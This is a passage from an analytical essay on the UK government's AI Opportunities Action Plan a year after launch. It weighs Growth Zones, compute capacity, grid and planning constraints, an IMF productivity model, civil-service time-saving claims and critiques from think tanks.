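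A year later the UK government said it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. Its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists five Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. That is nearly £1.9 million for each job, so the zones make little sense as an employment scheme. Their economic value depends on how people use the computing power they provide.

Britain's AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025, according to the infographic version of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). (One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second.) The 2024 figure was very low, and the target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened in July 2025 and is free for researchers to use, provides some of the capacity.

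The clearest results are in the health service. AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, and the UK government credits it with halving treatment time for stroke patients. The stroke claim is more impressive, since delayed treatment can leave a patient disabled. The number of scans measures how much hospitals use the software, not how many cancers it helped doctors catch earlier.

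Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, graded the year "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus", and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The unmet ones include a cross-economy "sandbox", where companies could try out AI products that current rules hinder, under official supervision. By January 2026 the government had only asked for evidence on it. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) judged that the money had arrived, but questioned whether "the plumbing is keeping up". A score of 38 out of 50 doesn't show whether it is, because an announcement can count as a commitment met. The government's own list of remaining work includes taking the zones "from designation to delivery".

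The plan comes closest to Colvile's concerns where it applies AI to the planning system. One tool, Extract, turns old planning documents into usable data, and officials expected to offer it to every council by spring 2026. The government is also paying for software to halve the time councils spend on the most straightforward applications, and eventually to make decisions almost instant. This would give council planners more time for difficult cases. But the simple applications are for things like loft conversions, which have little to do with Britain's stagnation. On Colvile's account, officials and neighbours have good reasons of their own to refuse large schemes. Better software would not change those reasons, and it could help councils refuse such schemes faster.

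No response from Colvile or the CPS to the Action Plan has been found, though they may well have published one. On housebuilding, the CPS saw "little sign" in January 2026 that the Labour government would reach its target of 1.5 million homes, according to Improve the News' *Centre for Policy Studies*, a page that collects the think tank's claims.

### Planning and power for data centres

Labour's diagnosis closely resembles the CPS's. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* identifies slow, inconsistent planning and delays in getting power as the biggest barriers to investment in data centres. A Labour government has therefore accepted, at least for one industry, that the British state is too slow to approve projects. It has not explained why a data centre should get a faster decision than a factory or a housing estate. Special zones are quicker to set up than a general reform,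 but they leave the ordinary system unchanged for everyone outside them.

The government expects Britain to need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, which would use the whole output of four large nuclear reactors, according to Electric Insights' *Britain’s AI ambitions depend on the grid*. Developers have put forward 140 data-centre proposals that together seek about 50 gigawatts, more than eight times as much. Many of these will presumably never be built, but each one takes up a place in the queue for a grid connection. Workplace Insight's *Britain’s AI ambitions face delays from planning and energy challenges, report warns* describes research that put the whole queue at more than 800 gigawatts and recommended more competition in building transmission lines, more low-carbon generation and a more strategic approach to connections. Free-marketeers would like the first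 proposal, but the last requires somebody in government to decide which projects to connect first.

Planning reform has not yet produced much evidence in Colvile's favour. In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026), at the University of Cambridge, found that bringing back mandatory housing targets and opening up some low-quality green-belt land had not stimulated housing starts, which remained below average. It also noted that the Planning and Infrastructure Act came into force only in December 2025, too late to have had any effect. Builders also need buyers who can afford a mortgage, so planning permission may be necessary for growth but not sufficient. Eighteen bad months for the construction industry don't refute Colvile's theory, but they weaken the case for expecting quick results from looser planning.

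Colvile is right that refusing to build has hidden victims, but his moral argument overlooks that building data centres can have them too. If the companies don't pay for the extra grid capacity, generation and backup supply that data centres need, other customers will. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, cut value added tax on household electricity from 5 per cent to zero from October. Zhou and Zou, writing for the London School of Economics, discussed that cut alongside the rising demand from data centres and asked how to share the costs fairly. The tax cut lowers bills but doesn't reduce the cost of supplying electricity. The obvious remedy is to charge data centres the full cost of the capacity they require, which a supporter of free markets could accept more easily than a subsidy. The government has partly done the opposite by offering energy discounts to Growth Zones in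 Scotland and the North East of England.

No comment by Colvile or the CPS on Burnham's government has been found, though the search was far from exhaustive.

### The IMF's estimate

Colvile's view that regulation holds back growth gets some support from the IMF. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) built a model of the British economy in which the spread of AI depends on conditions such as regulation and the supply of skills. In the model, halving regulatory constraints and increasing the supply of AI-related skills together raised the gains in output by two thirds.

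The two-thirds increase applies to the gain from AI, not to the economy as a whole. If AI would otherwise have made Britain 3 per cent richer, the changes would raise that to 5 per cent. That is still a lot of money for changes that need not cost the Treasury much, and it suggests that domestic policy matters a lot even when foreign companies build the best models.

The result supports the CPS less than it first appears to, though, because it combines deregulation with more training and so can't all be credited to cutting rules. A company that is free to use AI will gain little if it can't find anyone who knows how, and skilled staff will add little if rules stop them from using it. "Halving regulatory constraints" also leaves open which half a minister should remove. Some rules that slow AI down protect patients and bank customers, and a model of output may not count what those people would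 lose. The line-by-line method that Colvile and Clougherty used would be valuable here because it deals with actual laws.

Bellon and colleagues also treat economy-wide reform as a prerequisite, which fits Colvile's case for fixing planning and energy nationwide better than it fits Labour's special zones. But they find that investing in Britain's own AI capabilities has substantial value as insurance against supply chain disruption. Labour has set aside up to £500 million for this through its Sovereign AI Unit. A think tank that worries about a £1.5 trillion state would have to decide whether that protection was worth the money.

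### Time saved in the civil service

Ministers hope to save £45 billion by using technology to create a leaner state. The best-known evidence comes from a trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. More than 20,000 civil servants used it for three months for tasks such as drafting documents and summarising meetings, according to Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*. They reportedly saved 26 minutes a day each, about 6 per cent of a normal working day.

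Microsoft sells Copilot and so has an interest in the result, but the bigger problem is that the figure measures time saved rather than productivity, which is the amount of useful work a department does for the money it spends. Patrick Vallance, who became science minister in 2024, has cautioned that the two are not the same. An official who finishes a memo 26 minutes early might process another benefit claim, which would raise productivity, or she might write a second memo that nobody needs and that her colleagues then spend time reading. The taxpayer saves money only if the department gets more done or employs fewer people.

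A much larger survey suggests that the trial's average did not apply across the civil service. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reports that 27 per cent of civil servants said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The trial's average of 26 minutes a day amounts to more than two hours a week. The two findings are compatible, because the survey drew 343,961 responses in autumn 2025 and presumably included many people who had no AI tool or no use for one. But multiplying the trial's average by the whole workforce would badly overstate the total time saved.

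The probation service offers better evidence. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports that probation officers used a transcription tool called Justice Transcribe to summarise more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026, saving over 25,000 hours of staff time, or about ten minutes a meeting. The saving is modest and believable, and it comes from a specific task that officers already had to do. Officers can also look at the person in front of them instead of a notepad, a benefit the time figures don't include. Even here, the most important measure would be whether fewer people on probation reoffend.

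In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, asked for a "more robust and rigorous approach" to claims about AI productivity in the public sector. It warned that one productivity estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions and reshape the jobs of thousands of civil servants, according to Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. Anyone who shares the CPS's suspicion of public spending ought to agree, because a department that buys 20,000 software licences and keeps all its staff has made the state more expensive.

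### Speed and direction

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, objects to the Action Plan on different grounds. It argues that deploying AI faster without deciding what it is for is not a strategy, and that a government that only removes obstacles leaves this most important choice to companies. They will build whatever pays best, which may be a tool for selling advertisements or replacing call-centre staff when the country has more need of better social care.

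Colvile's work suggests a good reply, although he does not appear to have made it himself. Nobody in 2005 could have listed the uses of the smartphone, and an official trying to direct its development would probably have left out most of them. Cheap electricity, faster planning and simpler rules help even useful inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Directing development also requires people to approve projects, and each approval is another chance to refuse someone without anyone noticing what they lost.

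The reply works well for general conditions such as the grid, but much less well for public services, where the state is the customer. The health service had to choose to use AI for chest X-rays, and the Ministry of Justice had to choose to use it for probation meetings. Those two projects are among the most convincing in the government's record, probably because somebody decided what problem to solve before buying the software. The government also already makes choices in the private economy when it picks sites for Growth Zones and funds particular British companies, so it may as well be able to explain them.

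Burnham has since raised a doubt about speed that goes beyond the IPPR's. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reports that he warned in December 2026 that AI could develop faster than people can control it. In arguing for growth, Colvile counts the people whom delay harms. His argument is strongest for houses and power lines, where a mistake affects one place and the next project can avoid it. With AI, the subject of Burnham's warning, people might not get the chance to correct a mistake in a later project.
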